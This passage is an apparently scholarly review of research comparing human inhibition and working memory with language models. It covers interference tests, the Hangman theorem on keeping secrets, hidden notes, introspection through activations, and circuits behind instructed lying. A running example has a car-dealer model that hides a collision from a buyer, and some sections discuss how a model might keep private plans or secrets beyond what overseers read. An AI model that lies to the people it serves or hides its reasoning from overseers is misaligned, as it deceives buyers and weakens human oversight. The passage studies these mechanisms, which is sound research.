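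People and models did not differ reliably, however, on go/no-go, a test of withholding a response. The participant presses a key for one colour and does nothing for any other. People pressed when they should not have in 21% of cases and models in 25%. None of the nine largest models without written reasoning made this mistake. The human errors come largely from having to respond fast, and the text version has no time limit.

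### Interference in long contexts

A flanker or Stroop item contains one competing answer, but a long conversation can contain dozens because every correction or change of plan leaves the old version in the text. Proactive interference is the psychological term for older information making newer information harder to recall, as when someone who has moved house gives their previous address.

*Unable to Forget* (2025) tests how well language models handle interference from outdated information. The models read repeated updates to the same items and had to report the current values, with the outdated ones still in view. The researchers also made each value longer by joining several words, as in "AppleOrangeBanana", because people remember fewer words when the words are long. With the longest values, accuracy dropped to near zero for most models, and the best one, Grok-3-beta, got about 10% right.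 The researchers concluded that a longer context window does not by itself help a model handle interference. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but having room for a text is still different from finding the right version in it.

Patel, Wang and Fan tested leading models of the time on Stroop lists in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025; published in PNAS Nexus in 2026) and found that performance broke down as the lists grew longer. They concluded that attention in transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, lacks executive control. Leins, Haase and colleagues cite the paper in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) for one possible explanation of why models stray from an assigned character in long conversations.

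In January 2025, researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was already several months old. *AI fails classic attention test*, a news release from PNAS Nexus, describes how they gave it an image of ten colour words in conflicting colours, with no instructions. The model recognised the Stroop test and listed each word with its colour, but got only seven of the ten right.

Patel and colleagues' conclusion about architecture goes beyond this evidence. All 54 of Hou and colleagues' models were language models that answered in text, and the largest had only slightly more trouble with Stroop items than people did. If attention ruled out executive control, larger models should not do this much better. Patel and colleagues could answer that single items are too easy and that the breakdown comes only with long lists. But a model working through a long list in an image can also lose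 its place or misread a colour, and neither mistake is a failure to suppress a word.

### Telling a model not to mention something

Keeping a secret requires a kind of inhibition that none of these tests measures directly. The dealer in the car example tells the model not to mention a collision, and this instruction puts the word into the context window. In experiments that Daniel Wegner and colleagues published in 1987, people told not to think of a white bear found that the thought came back. Psychologists call this ironic rebound, and part of their explanation is that checking whether you are thinking of something requires bringing it to mind.

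Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, claim that language models show the same effect. They gave nine models prompts that set a topic and banned a word, such as an instruction to write about farm animals without mentioning sheep. Filler text of up to 1,024 tokens followed, and the researchers then measured the probability that the model gave to "sheep" as the next word. Their measure of rebound for a filler of length *ℓ* is

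Δ(*ℓ*) = log₂ *p*(banned word after filler of length *ℓ*) − average log₂ *p*(banned word after the longest fillers)

The result is in bits, and each bit is a doubling of the probability. If "sheep" has a probability of 1 in 64 just after the ban and 1 in 1,024 after the longest filler, then Δ is −6 − (−10) = 4 bits, which Mann and colleagues would count as rebound.

But both sides of the subtraction include the ban, so the measure shows only that the word is more likely soon after the ban than long after it. That would also happen if the ban had no effect, because language models tend to repeat words they have just read, and this tendency can weaken as other text intervenes. If the prompt had said "The last chapter was about sheep" instead, the probability of "sheep" might well have started high and fallen in the same way. In almost every combination of model and filler, the supposed rebound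 had dropped to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of filler lengths, as one would expect from the fading effect of a recent word.

Mann and colleagues also describe a neutral condition without the ban, and a second score that compares it with the banned condition at the same filler length. But removing "do not mention sheep" also removes the only mention of sheep, so this comparison too confounds the effect of the ban with the effect of mentioning the word. Separating the two would require a prompt that mentions the word without banning it, and the researchers don't describe one.

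To find the parts responsible for the rebound, they switched off, one at a time, the attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are the units that carry out attention within each layer. Of more than a thousand heads, 15 to 20 produced most of the rebound. These heads raise the probability of a banned word, but here too, they might raise the probability of any recent word. At least five of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, were trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so they might be poor at interpreting a ban. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the most recent models, showed almost no rebound and in some conditions showed the opposite effect.

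Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, come closer to the missing comparison. They asked models to describe a scene, such as an arctic landscape. The prompt either ended there or also told the model to include a white bear, not to mention one, or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers. Another version banned "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" without naming the bear. They tested 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they trained a probe to estimate from the model's activations how strongly the concept was present.

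The probes gave the highest scores when the prompt asked for the concept, lower scores when it banned the concept, and by far the lowest when the concept was absent. This ordering counts against ironic rebound, which predicts that a banned concept will be more active than a requested one. Ramnauth and Scassellati state that their experiments did not consistently support the strong form of the effect. Some attention heads attended more to the banned words than to the requested ones, but on average attention to the banned words was lower.

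The models also never used the banned word, which appeared in 10% of answers when the prompt did not bring the concept up and 48% when the prompt asked for it. Descriptions written under a ban were still closer in meaning to the banned concept than those written without one, but only slightly, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. For example, a model told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

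It is less surprising that the banned concept was readable in the activations. When the researchers averaged activations over the whole prompt, the gap between the banned and absent conditions was largest at the first layer, where a probe may mostly be detecting the words "white bear" themselves. At the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, the trace of a directly banned concept was strongest in the early layers and then faded, while a requested concept stayed readable. This pattern would be expected if the model had processed the ban and was going to leave the bear out. But like the other study, this one has no prompt that merely mentions the bear, so we can't tell how much of the trace comes from the ban.

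### Larger models and written reasoning

Hou and colleagues repeated their comparisons on the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, none of which wrote out reasoning before answering. The last two columns below show the models' score minus the human score, so a negative number means the models made fewer errors than people.

| Measure | People | Difference, all 54 models | Difference, nine largest |
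|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors from conflict | .051 | +.320 | +.043 |
| Flanker: extra errors from conflict | .059 | +.065 | +.100 |
| Go/no-go: pressing when one should not | .214 | +.040 | −.214 |
| 2-back: false matches on ordinary letters | .071 | +.257 | +.351 |
| Digit span: forward minus backward accuracy | .047 | +.372 | +.151 |

The large Stroop excess mostly disappears in the bigger models, but there are only nine of them, so the estimate is uncertain (95% interval −.031 to .142). Hou and colleagues also found that interference did not reliably rise or fall with model size across the whole panel. False matches in the 2-back test are no less common in the bigger models. Size therefore seems to help models hold back a competing word more than it helps them keep track of which letter matters now, but the two results come from different tasks and may have other causes.

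Written reasoning improved accuracy more clearly on the flanker test. De Langis and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to reason in writing, and accuracy on incongruent strings rose from .471 to .910. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose from .638 to .985. The reasoning models wrote hundreds or even thousands of tokens for a choice that people make in less than half a second. They wrote as much when all the letters agreed as when they did not.

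The two studies had different results on whether reasoning helps models with memory tests. De Langis and colleagues found that it gave no consistent benefit on backward digit span or reading span, because the models often repeated the same steps without reaching an answer or made up items that were not in the test. But among the models Hou and colleagues tested, the only ones that did well at 2-back were three small models that reasoned in writing, and they told matches from lures better than people did. Reasoning may have helped at 2-back because the models could write out which letters to compare.

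Reasoning helped little with card sorting. A reasoning version of Qwen with 8 billion parameters got 53% right at best, and the reasoning version of Llama got no more than 30%. Their reasoning often ran past a limit of 30,000 tokens, and they sometimes abandoned a rule right after feedback that it was correct. These models had learned to reason on quite different problems, and de Langis and colleagues think that training on tasks like these could make their reasoning more useful.

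Both studies leave out the large commercial models, and de Langis and colleagues' six main models all date from 2024. The leading models have improved quickly since then, so low scores in these tables may no longer apply to the best models. Comparisons within a study, such as between large and small models or between results with and without reasoning, are likely to hold longer than the scores themselves.

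### Whether the text versions test the same abilities

Conflict mainly slows people down. *Pulse Focus* (2026) analyses Stroop data from 466 adults, in which conflict slowed responses by 114 milliseconds on average while accuracy stayed above 95%. A model can't slow down unless it writes more, so its difficulty can appear only as errors or lower probabilities. Comparing human and model errors therefore compares people who could take longer with models that could not. The people in Hou and colleagues' human data also didn't take the text versions of the tests. A person who read "the word RED, ink colour blue" at leisure would hardly ever get it wrong, so the gap between people and models would be wider on those versions.

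It is also unclear what a model has to inhibit in a written Stroop item. Reading is automatic for people, unlike naming colours. In the text version, both answers are written words, and nothing makes "red" a more automatic answer than "blue", except perhaps that it comes first or is in capitals.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) describes a Stroop-style test for text. The prompt gives a familiar word a temporary meaning, such as "forest" for "doctor", and the competing answer is a word normally associated with it, such as "hospital". The control condition replaces "doctor" with "class", a word without strong associations, and keeps the same two possible answers. The familiar meaning interfered with the temporary one in all 11 settings tested, which included models from four families. The interference was generally stronger when the model had a stronger initial preference for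 the familiar answer. Accuracy scores can miss this interference, because a model may still give the right answer even when the interference has lowered that answer's probability.

Even in people, a Stroop score is an imperfect measure of inhibition. *Working memory supports rapid talker and accent accommodation* notes that people's Stroop and flanker scores do not always correlate, although psychologists use both to measure attentional control. In *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences*, people looked at words and colours without doing a task. The relative timing of their brain responses to the two was related to how much Stroop interference they showed, which suggests that part of the interference comes from the speed of perception.

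Hou and colleagues checked whether the tests group together as their names imply. Knowing a model's scores on other tests of the same kind, such as the other two tests of cognitive control, only slightly improved predictions of its score on a given test, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. Most of what the tests had in common was associated with model size (a correlation of .80). So nobody has yet shown that "inhibition" names a single ability in language models, and a model's Stroop score may not predict how it handles other kinds of conflict.

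### What the tests suggest about lying

Models copy almost perfectly on digit span, which fits the transcript view. A model playing the car seller should have little trouble repeating what it told the buyer about the scratch. Using the right account at the right moment is harder, because the context window contains two histories of the same door, one in which a workshop replaced it and one in which a previous owner had a scratch resprayed. This resembles the tests of interference, except that neither version is out of date, since the model needs both.

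Poor card sorting matters less for the car seller because the dealer has written down when to lie and when to be honest, so the model doesn't have to work out the rule from feedback. It would have to if the buyer became sceptical and the story about the scratch needed to change. The card-sorting results suggest that the older models might have missed the buyer's scepticism, or changed the story when it was working.

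In Stroop and flanker tests, a participant can completely ignore the information to be suppressed, such as the word RED, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to know which answers to avoid. The altered meanings in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* are more like lying, since there, too, an instruction supports one answer and training may favour another. This kind of interference could weaken a lie even if it rarely affected any single reply. If the truth has a 3% chance of slipping out each time the buyer asks about the car's history, independently of the other times, the chance of ten denials in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The seller would then reveal the truth in roughly one in four such conversations.

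The white-bear experiments suggest that a model can easily leave out a word such as "collision" when told to. That doesn't mean it can keep the word out of its written reasoning. Its reply may also contain something close to the forbidden subject, as with semantic leakage in children, such as an unprompted assurance about the doors' alignment. Ramnauth and Scassellati measured only a small pull toward the forbidden subject, but they tested scene descriptions, where nobody was asking questions designed to bring the subject up.

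None of these studies tested whether models with better scores are better liars. Even in children and young people, the link between executive function and lying is weak. Huan and colleagues found that larger models lie better, and larger models also do better on several of these tests. But size improves many other abilities too, so the two results together can't show that better inhibition makes models better at lying.

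## Whether a model can hold a private fact without writing it down

In Hangman, one player, the host, chooses a word and draws a dash for each letter, and the other player guesses letters. The host has to remember the word, because every answer must be true of it. A person can do this without writing it down. A language model that hosts the game in an ordinary chat may have only the dashes and letters to work from on its next turn, which is the same information the player has.

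The car seller would have the same difficulty if the dealer let it choose the lowest price it would accept. Suppose it privately settles on £7,400, and the buyer later offers £7,450. It should accept, but if it has lost the figure, it might refuse. The buyer would see nothing odd, although the model has turned down a sale it had decided to make.

### The Hangman theorem

Baldelli and colleagues give a proof that this is more than a weakness of particular models. They write the public history after *t* rounds as

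*H*(*t*) = (*x*(1), *y*(1), …, *x*(*t*), *y*(*t*))

where each *x* is a message from the user and each *y* is the reply. A public-only agent chooses its reply with probabilities that depend on this history, the latest message and nothing else:

*y*(*t*) ~ π(· | *H*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*))

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that turns text into probabilities for each possible reply. In a game like Hangman, the host first chooses a secret *s* from a set *D*, such as the words in a dictionary. From then on, the rules of the game, *R*, determine the only correct reply:

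*y*(*t*) = *R*(*s*, *H*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*))

The host has to meet two requirements. Hidden-state consistency means that all its replies are correct for one fixed secret. Public underdetermination means that, until the rules single out the secret, the conversation also fits at least one other secret. Without the second requirement, a host could meet the first by announcing its word at the start. The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

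Suppose that the board shows c_t and that the player has already tried "u" without success, so that only "cat" and "cot" remain. The player guesses "a". If the secret is "cat", the host must answer yes, and if it is "cot", the host must answer no. But a public-only agent sees the same history in both cases, so it has the same probability *q* of answering yes. If the two words are equally likely to be the secret, the probability of a correct reply is

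½ · *q* + ½ · (1 − *q*) = ½

This holds for any value of *q*. For example, an agent that always answers yes is right whenever the secret is "cat" and wrong whenever it is "cot". The general proof works the same way. If two secrets fit the history and some question has a different correct reply for each, a single set of probabilities has to match both replies, which is impossible.

An agent can make every reply fit the earlier ones without ever having chosen a word, and the player may never notice. If the agent answers yes to the guess that completes "cat", the game ends as if that had been the word all along.

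### Secrets that a model can work out again

The proof requires that the secret can vary while the public history stays the same. But if a model always picked "cat" in three-letter games, it could answer each guess correctly using only the public history, because it could arrive at the same word again on every turn. A player who didn't know this couldn't rule out "cot" until a guess distinguished the two words.

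This model meets both requirements as Baldelli and colleagues define them, since consistency means only that the replies fit some fixed secret. Their proof shows that no public-only agent can host the game correctly for every secret in *D*, which is a narrower claim than the wording of the theorem. The result therefore covers secrets that the host chooses afresh, but not secrets that the model's weights or the public text already determine.

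The exception could matter in practice, because models' choices are far from random. When the researchers asked models to reveal their Hangman words, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, very strongly preferred "planet". The smaller GPT-OSS-20B favoured "python", and Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards "apple". In a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, both GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B favoured sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease. A model without a single favourite could also base its choice on the wording of the player's first message, and reach the same choice whenever it rereads that message.

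The text and the weights determine a model's activations, so almost nothing is random until the software picks a token. A model therefore cannot make a random choice without writing it down. Either the model could reach the same choice again from the same text, or the choice depends on a randomly picked token and is therefore in the text. That token may be in the public reply, perhaps in a form that means nothing to the player, such as opening with "Great!" instead of "Sure!". If it is in the chain of thought, the choice lasts only as long as the software keeps the reasoning.

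The theorem does not cover the collision, because the dealer's hidden instructions state it and the car seller is therefore not a public-only agent. Baldelli and colleagues make the same distinction between their games and earlier experiments in which the researchers assigned the secret. Whether the theorem covers the price limit depends on how the model reached it. If the instructions give the purchase price and the profit that the dealer wants, the model may calculate £7,400 each time. If it picked £7,400 from a range of equally sensible figures, it will need a written record to stick to it.

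### Testing hosts with forked conversations

A game can look consistent even if the host has no secret word, so Baldelli and colleagues tested whether the model had one. A simple program played four turns against the model, then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, it asked the host to reveal the word. In each of five others, it named a different word that fitted the board and asked whether that was the secret, allowing only "yes" or "no". One of the five was the revealed word. A host with a word in mind should say yes to that one and no to the other four. In the diagnosis game, the program asked about symptoms and then about five illnesses that fitted the answers. The researchers ran each combination of model, game and memory system 50 times.

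A host without a word has little chance of passing by luck. The branches are separate, so its answer about one candidate cannot guide its answer about another. If it says yes to every candidate with the same probability *p*, it passes with probability

*p*(1 − *p*)⁴

This is highest when *p* is one fifth, and even then it is only about 8%.

The four models in the study were the two sizes of GPT-OSS and two sizes of Qwen3. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among them. The private-notes results are for the version in which each update rewrites the whole note.

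| What the model could read besides the conversation | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Excerpts that a retrieval system saved from the conversation | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private note that the model could edit when it chose | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private note that the software had updated after every reply | 76–100% | 18–96% |

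Without any extra memory, the models did about as well at Hangman as a host with no word. But in the diagnosis game, GPT-OSS-120B passed 26% of runs, well above 8%. It may have picked the same favoured illness again in each branch, although the researchers didn't test this. Strongly favouring one answer was evidently not enough in Hangman, where the same model passed only 12% of runs. To reject another word that fits the board, the model would first have to work out that its own word is "planet", and a question about the other word may not prompt it to do so.

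Some hosts failed by confirming other words as well as the one they had revealed, which the researchers call over-confirmation. Others denied the revealed word and confirmed a different one, or denied all five. GPT-OSS-20B usually denied everything, as did GPT-OSS-120B when it played a patient. When GPT-OSS-120B hosted Hangman, it often confirmed several words. For a host with no word, five denials are arguably the most accurate answers available, since the test did not allow it to answer that there was no word.

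A host could also fail by revealing the secret before anyone asked for it. Qwen3-32B often did this when playing the patient, and Baldelli and colleagues suspect this was because it was trained to be open and helpful. It passed at most 20% of the diagnosis runs, whatever kind of memory it had. Its low scores in that game may therefore be due more to leaking the illness than to forgetting it.

The researchers conclude that retrieval systems are no better than having no memory. Their Hangman results support this, because the excerpts these systems saved held the rules and the player's guesses but never the secret. The diagnosis results are less clear, because the retrieval system Mem0 raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 26% to 50%, close to the 54% the model reached with all its reasoning.

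With only fifty runs, results can vary a good deal by chance, so differences of about ten points between two kinds of memory mean little. With its reasoning retained, GPT-OSS-120B passed 82% of Hangman runs in the main experiment but 94% to 100% when the researchers repeated the test with forks after two, four, six or eight turns. Keeping the reasoning clearly helps, though, because the same model passed only 8% to 18% of those repeated runs without memory.

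### What the software keeps between turns

On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also played Hangman with three commercial chat services. Google's Gemini 3, which shows users a summary of its reasoning, chose "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the player asked whether there was an "A", the summary for the second turn gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no "A", which was true of "JUNGLE" but not of "GALAXY". ChatGPT and Claude played along in the same way. When challenged, all three services admitted that they had no stored word, but the player's question was leading, so Gemini's switch between words is better evidence.

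Gemini had evidently lost its first choice by the second turn. The researchers attribute this to chat systems discarding reasoning when a turn ends, and they cite documentation from OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, as it stood in September and November 2025. Retention depends on the software around the model, so a provider can change it without retraining the model, and a service may no longer work as it did in 2025. The definition of a turn also matters, because an agent may search the web and run programs many times before it reports back. If its reasoning is cleared only after the report, it could keep a private plan through all of those steps.

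Keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much text as the other forms of memory, and the amount kept growing. The private notes usually stayed under 100 tokens. They had one part for goals and plans, one for facts and one for current observations. In one game of Hangman, the note recorded that the word was "planet", that five lives remained and that the player had guessed "d", "a" and "t".

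Models with a notebook did not always use it well. Qwen3-32B passed 12% of Hangman runs when it decided for itself when to edit its note, and 92% when the software sent it a separate request after each reply to update the note. That request included the model's reasoning from the turn that had just ended, so the model could record a word it had chosen there before the software discarded the reasoning.

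A note of this kind is hidden from the player, but whoever runs the software can read it, because the software stores it as ordinary text and inserts it into the model's prompt. If the car seller kept such a note and the software saved it, a manager at the dealership who looked at it could in principle find the price limit and the story about the scratch in a few lines, without reading pages of reasoning. The models in this experiment had no reason to mislead anyone who might read their notes, so their frankness is weak evidence of what a model that had such a reason would write.

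### Thinking about one thing while writing another

A model might not need text to remember something while it writes a single reply. It could hold the information in its activations, even if nothing private survives until the next reply.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told several Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other trials the instruction was not to think about it. To measure the effect, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it was about to talk about aquariums and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a list of numbers *v* that stood for the concept. The next step was to compare *v* with the hidden state *h* at each token of the sentence:

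cos(*h*, *v*) = (*h* · *v*) / (|*h*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, though both times its task was to write only the sentence. The signal came in bursts at some tokens, in no obvious pattern. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still present at the last layer, where it could push the model towards saying the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, one of the newest models Lindsey tested, it had faded to the level of unrelated words by the last layer. The newer model seems better able to think about a word without this affecting its output.

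When told not to think about the word, most models still represented it more strongly than unrelated words. This looks like the white-bear effect, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar result in those terms. The forbidden concept was less active than a requested one but much more active than an unmentioned one. Words such as "damn" and "failure" often appeared in the activations alongside it.

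Here too, the leftover signal could come from the mere mention of the word. Lindsey tried prompts that mentioned the word without giving an instruction, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The gap between positive and negative versions shrank or disappeared, so the models were responding to the instruction and not just to the word "don't". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a bare mention could activate a concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. This is enough to explain the leftover signal without supposing that trying to suppress a thought brings it back.

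In these experiments the model holds the word for one sentence. The word stays in the prompt, so attention can fetch it again at every token, as with the digits in a span test. The results show that a model can keep a second subject active beside its main task, but not that it has stored anything. Gurnee and colleagues' character-counting test comes closer to showing storage, because the number that the model needs never appears in the text. They asked Claude to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. At the end of a line with 40 characters, their lens showed "forty", along with near misses such as 39 and 41.

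### Reading earlier activations through the cache

A result that a model computes but doesn't write down can last beyond the current token only if the model reads it from the key-value cache at later tokens. To test whether models can do this, researchers have inserted concepts into the activations of earlier text and then asked the models about them.

In one of Lindsey's experiments, the model read a sentence and was asked what word came to mind. The experimenter wrote the model's answer for it, using a random word such as "bread", and in the next turn asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models usually said it was an accident. But when the experimenter added the concept of bread to the activations on the earlier sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 more often claimed the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the concept after the planted answer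 had no similar effect. The model was apparently checking the answer against its own activations from before the answer appeared.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, separated the planted concept from the question more strictly. They injected a concept into the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first turn of a fixed conversation. They then removed the injection but kept the cache, and asked in the second turn whether someone had injected a concept. The text was the same with or without the injection, so the model could detect it only through the cache.

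An injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the prompt offered no explanation, but from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document on how a model might read its earlier states. The model could also often pick the concept from a list of nine. With the best of 24 prompts, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, out of a possible 3.17. It almost always recognised "programming" but never recognised "cats" or "bread".

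Part of the effect may be a general disturbance. Injection hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. A general disturbance does not explain the model's success in naming concepts. The logit lens showed "yes" close to certain a few layers below the top, before the last layers lowered its probability again. A model that answers "no" may therefore still have the information in its activations.

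*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how attention retrieves a planted concept. The researchers changed the hidden state at one of ten marked tokens and asked three small open models which token it was. The models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. One group of attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any change. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position, and when the researchers redirected these heads' attention to another token, the model usually reported that token instead.

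These scores overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that were easiest to locate. False alarms were also common in some versions of the test. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, the Llama model reported a change in 87% of the trials that had none. Lindsey likewise describes the ability as highly unreliable in Claude.

Still, in all of these experiments, later tokens could use information that was in earlier activations but not in the text. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, that information lasted into the next turn. A model with an altered cache is no longer a public-only agent, so it could in principle host Hangman with a planted word. But the experimenters chose and planted the concepts. In an ordinary conversation, reading the cache can spare the car seller from rebuilding a plan, but the cache cannot preserve a random choice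 that the model never wrote down.

### How much fits in the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues studied the activations a model produces when nobody has planted anything in them. They use "global workspace" to mean a small set of representations that many parts of the model can read and that the model can report, control and reason with. Their candidate for this workspace is the J-space, the part of the activations that their lens translates into words.

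To test whether reports come from the J-space, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction throughout the prompt, Claude said "Rugby". They then repeated such swaps with fuller representations of each concept, split into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping it moved the new answer into the model's top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part. The experiment does not show how long Claude had been thinking of soccer. It may have picked the sport only as it reached the end of the prompt, and it might pick the same one again if asked to start over.

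One representation can also serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as we would expect if separate processes read from a shared store. Across a wider range of subjects, the plain swap produced the correct new answer in only 76 of 192 trials. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which the model may handle outside the J-space or represent in a form that the lens misses.

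For a lying model, the number of ideas it can hold at once matters less than how many steps it can take with them before it has to write. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude had "spider" in its J-space, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, this kind of swap redirected the answer in 54% of trials with the smallest Claude model tested and 70% with the two larger ones. Claude Opus 4.5 also worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single forward pass, without writing anything down. At the last token of the prompt, 21 was the first to reach the top of the lens's ranking, 42 followed a few layers later, and 49 came only in the final layers, so the three dependent steps finished with few layers to spare.

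The count of about 25 active concepts overstates how many separate ideas fit in the J-space, because one word can activate several related concepts. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The later estimate of about six that Dehaene and Naccache discuss is therefore a better guide to how many separate parts of a story could be active together.

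The evidence only covers information held for between a few words and a line of text. In the middle layers, the top word in the lens tended to stay the same across neighbouring tokens more than it would by chance. When Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme before Claude began the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the plan also shaped the word before the rhyme. The car seller could plan the end of a sentence in the same way, and steer the sentence towards the car park before writing "scratch".

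Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active directions at every token, over a range of layers, but spared those for words that the model was about to say. Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions. When they did this over the widest range of layers, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step, like the one about the spider, fell close to zero. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers infer that the written working held the intermediate steps that the J-space would otherwise have held.

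## What happens to the true answer inside a model that lies

A model told to lie about the capital of Australia might retrieve "Canberra", suppress it and answer with another city. Or it might go straight from the instruction to a plausible wrong city, without "Canberra" ever being a candidate answer, which can be called construction. Of these two processes, only suppression resembles inhibition in people.

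The difference can be stated in terms of the scores that the model gives to possible words. Every part of every layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the final score of a word is roughly a sum of contributions:

score(Canberra) ≈ Σ *U*(Canberra) · *c*(*i*)

Here *c*(*i*) is what part *i* adds to the hidden state at the last position, and *U*(Canberra) is the set of numbers for that word in the matrix *U*. The sum is approximate because the model rescales the hidden state before it computes the scores. Under suppression, some parts raise the score of "Canberra" and others lower it again. Under construction, no part raises that score much, and the model outputs the lie because other parts raise the score of "Sydney" or "Melbourne".

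### From the question mark to "Melbourne"

Huan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for a one-word answer, told it to lie or deceive the user, and then asked for the capital of Australia. The model had therefore already processed the instruction to lie when it reached the question mark, but the logit lens still showed "Canberra" there with high confidence in the late layers. The prediction switched only at the last layer, to the marker that ends the user's turn, which the chat format required next.

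Two positions later, at a marker that introduces the model's reply, the lens showed several candidate lies, including New York, Sydney and Perth, and the probabilities were more spread out than at the question mark. At the final position before the answer, the lens showed "Melbourne".

The truth and the lies appeared at different positions, each with its own hidden state, so the shift from a true answer to several lies and then to a single one may not be suppression, though it looks much like it. The model may compute "Canberra" after any question about Australia's capital, whether or not later positions use it. Erasing the "Canberra" signal at the question mark could test this. The model should then sometimes name Canberra by accident if it uses the true answer to avoid saying it, and should lie as well as before if it builds its lies directly.

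Huan and colleagues tested which parts of the model the lie depends on by setting the output of chosen parts to zero or blocking attention between chosen positions. They averaged the effect over 200 examples. A second language model graded each answer on a scale from the truth to a persuasive lie. Nonsense got a low grade, as the truth did, so they checked separately that the model had gone back to telling the truth when they switched off its small networks.

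The results trace a route through the layers that starts with the small networks at the formatting tokens. Attention carries information about the subject, "Australia", to these tokens around layer 10, and information from words such as "lie" and "deceive" around layers 11 and 12. The last position, which produces the first word of the answer, reads the combined result around layer 13. Blocking any of these links made the model worse at lying. It is uncertain whether the information about the subject arrives before the information about lying, because the researchers blocked attention in windows of five layers. The window labelled "layer 10" covers layers 8 to 12 and overlaps with the window for the words about lying.

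Huan and colleagues call the formatting tokens a scratchpad because the model can use the activations at those positions to combine the subject with the instruction. Disabling the same parts while the model was answering honestly made little difference, so they concluded that the model uses the tokens this way only when it lies.

The claim depends on these interventions because the lens alone shows no such contrast. When the model answered honestly, the correct city also appeared in late layers several times before the model was due to give it. A plain honest answer is also not the ideal comparison, because naming the capital takes only one fact, while lying about it means combining a fact with an instruction. A fairer comparison would be to ask the model for an Australian city that is not the capital, which takes much the same work without deception. If that answer also depended on the formatting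 tokens, the scratchpad would be a place for combining information in general, not just for lying. Baherwani and colleagues' finding that meaningless filler helps models with artificial problems makes this more likely.

Huan and colleagues repeated the interventions on Qwen2.5-7B and found a similar structure somewhat later, at layers 13 to 23. So the pattern isn't unique to Llama, though both models are small by current standards.

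### Twelve attention heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 in all. Most of them barely affect lying. Huan and colleagues looked for the important ones by finding the head whose removal reduced lying the most, then the head whose removal along with the first reduced it the most, and so on. With twelve heads switched off, the model gave wrong answers when told to lie only about as often as it normally did by mistake.

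The effect carried over to longer answers. When the researchers told the model to make up something untrue about Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, it described him as a line cook from New Orleans. When they switched off twenty attention heads and repeated the instruction, it gave a true answer about him.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) describes two earlier studies. In 2023, Campbell, Ren and Guo also traced lying to a small part of a model, finding that instructed lying in Llama-2-70B was located in 46 heads across five layers. Halawi and colleagues gave models examples with wrong labels and found that the middle layers worked out the right label, but later heads then copied the wrong one from the examples.

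Removing Huan and colleagues' twelve heads made the true answer more likely, but the heads could have been either holding back the truth or building the lie. Suppose the model is choosing between two cities, with a score of 6 for "Sydney" (the lie) and 3 for "Canberra" (the truth). It then gives "Canberra" a probability of about 5%. Removing a head that had been lowering the score of "Canberra" by 5 points raises that probability to 88%, and so does removing a head that had been raising the score of "Sydney" by 5 points. Huan and colleagues report only the probability of the truth, which can't separate the two cases. Measuring what each head adds to the score of the true answer and to the score of the lie would be more informative.

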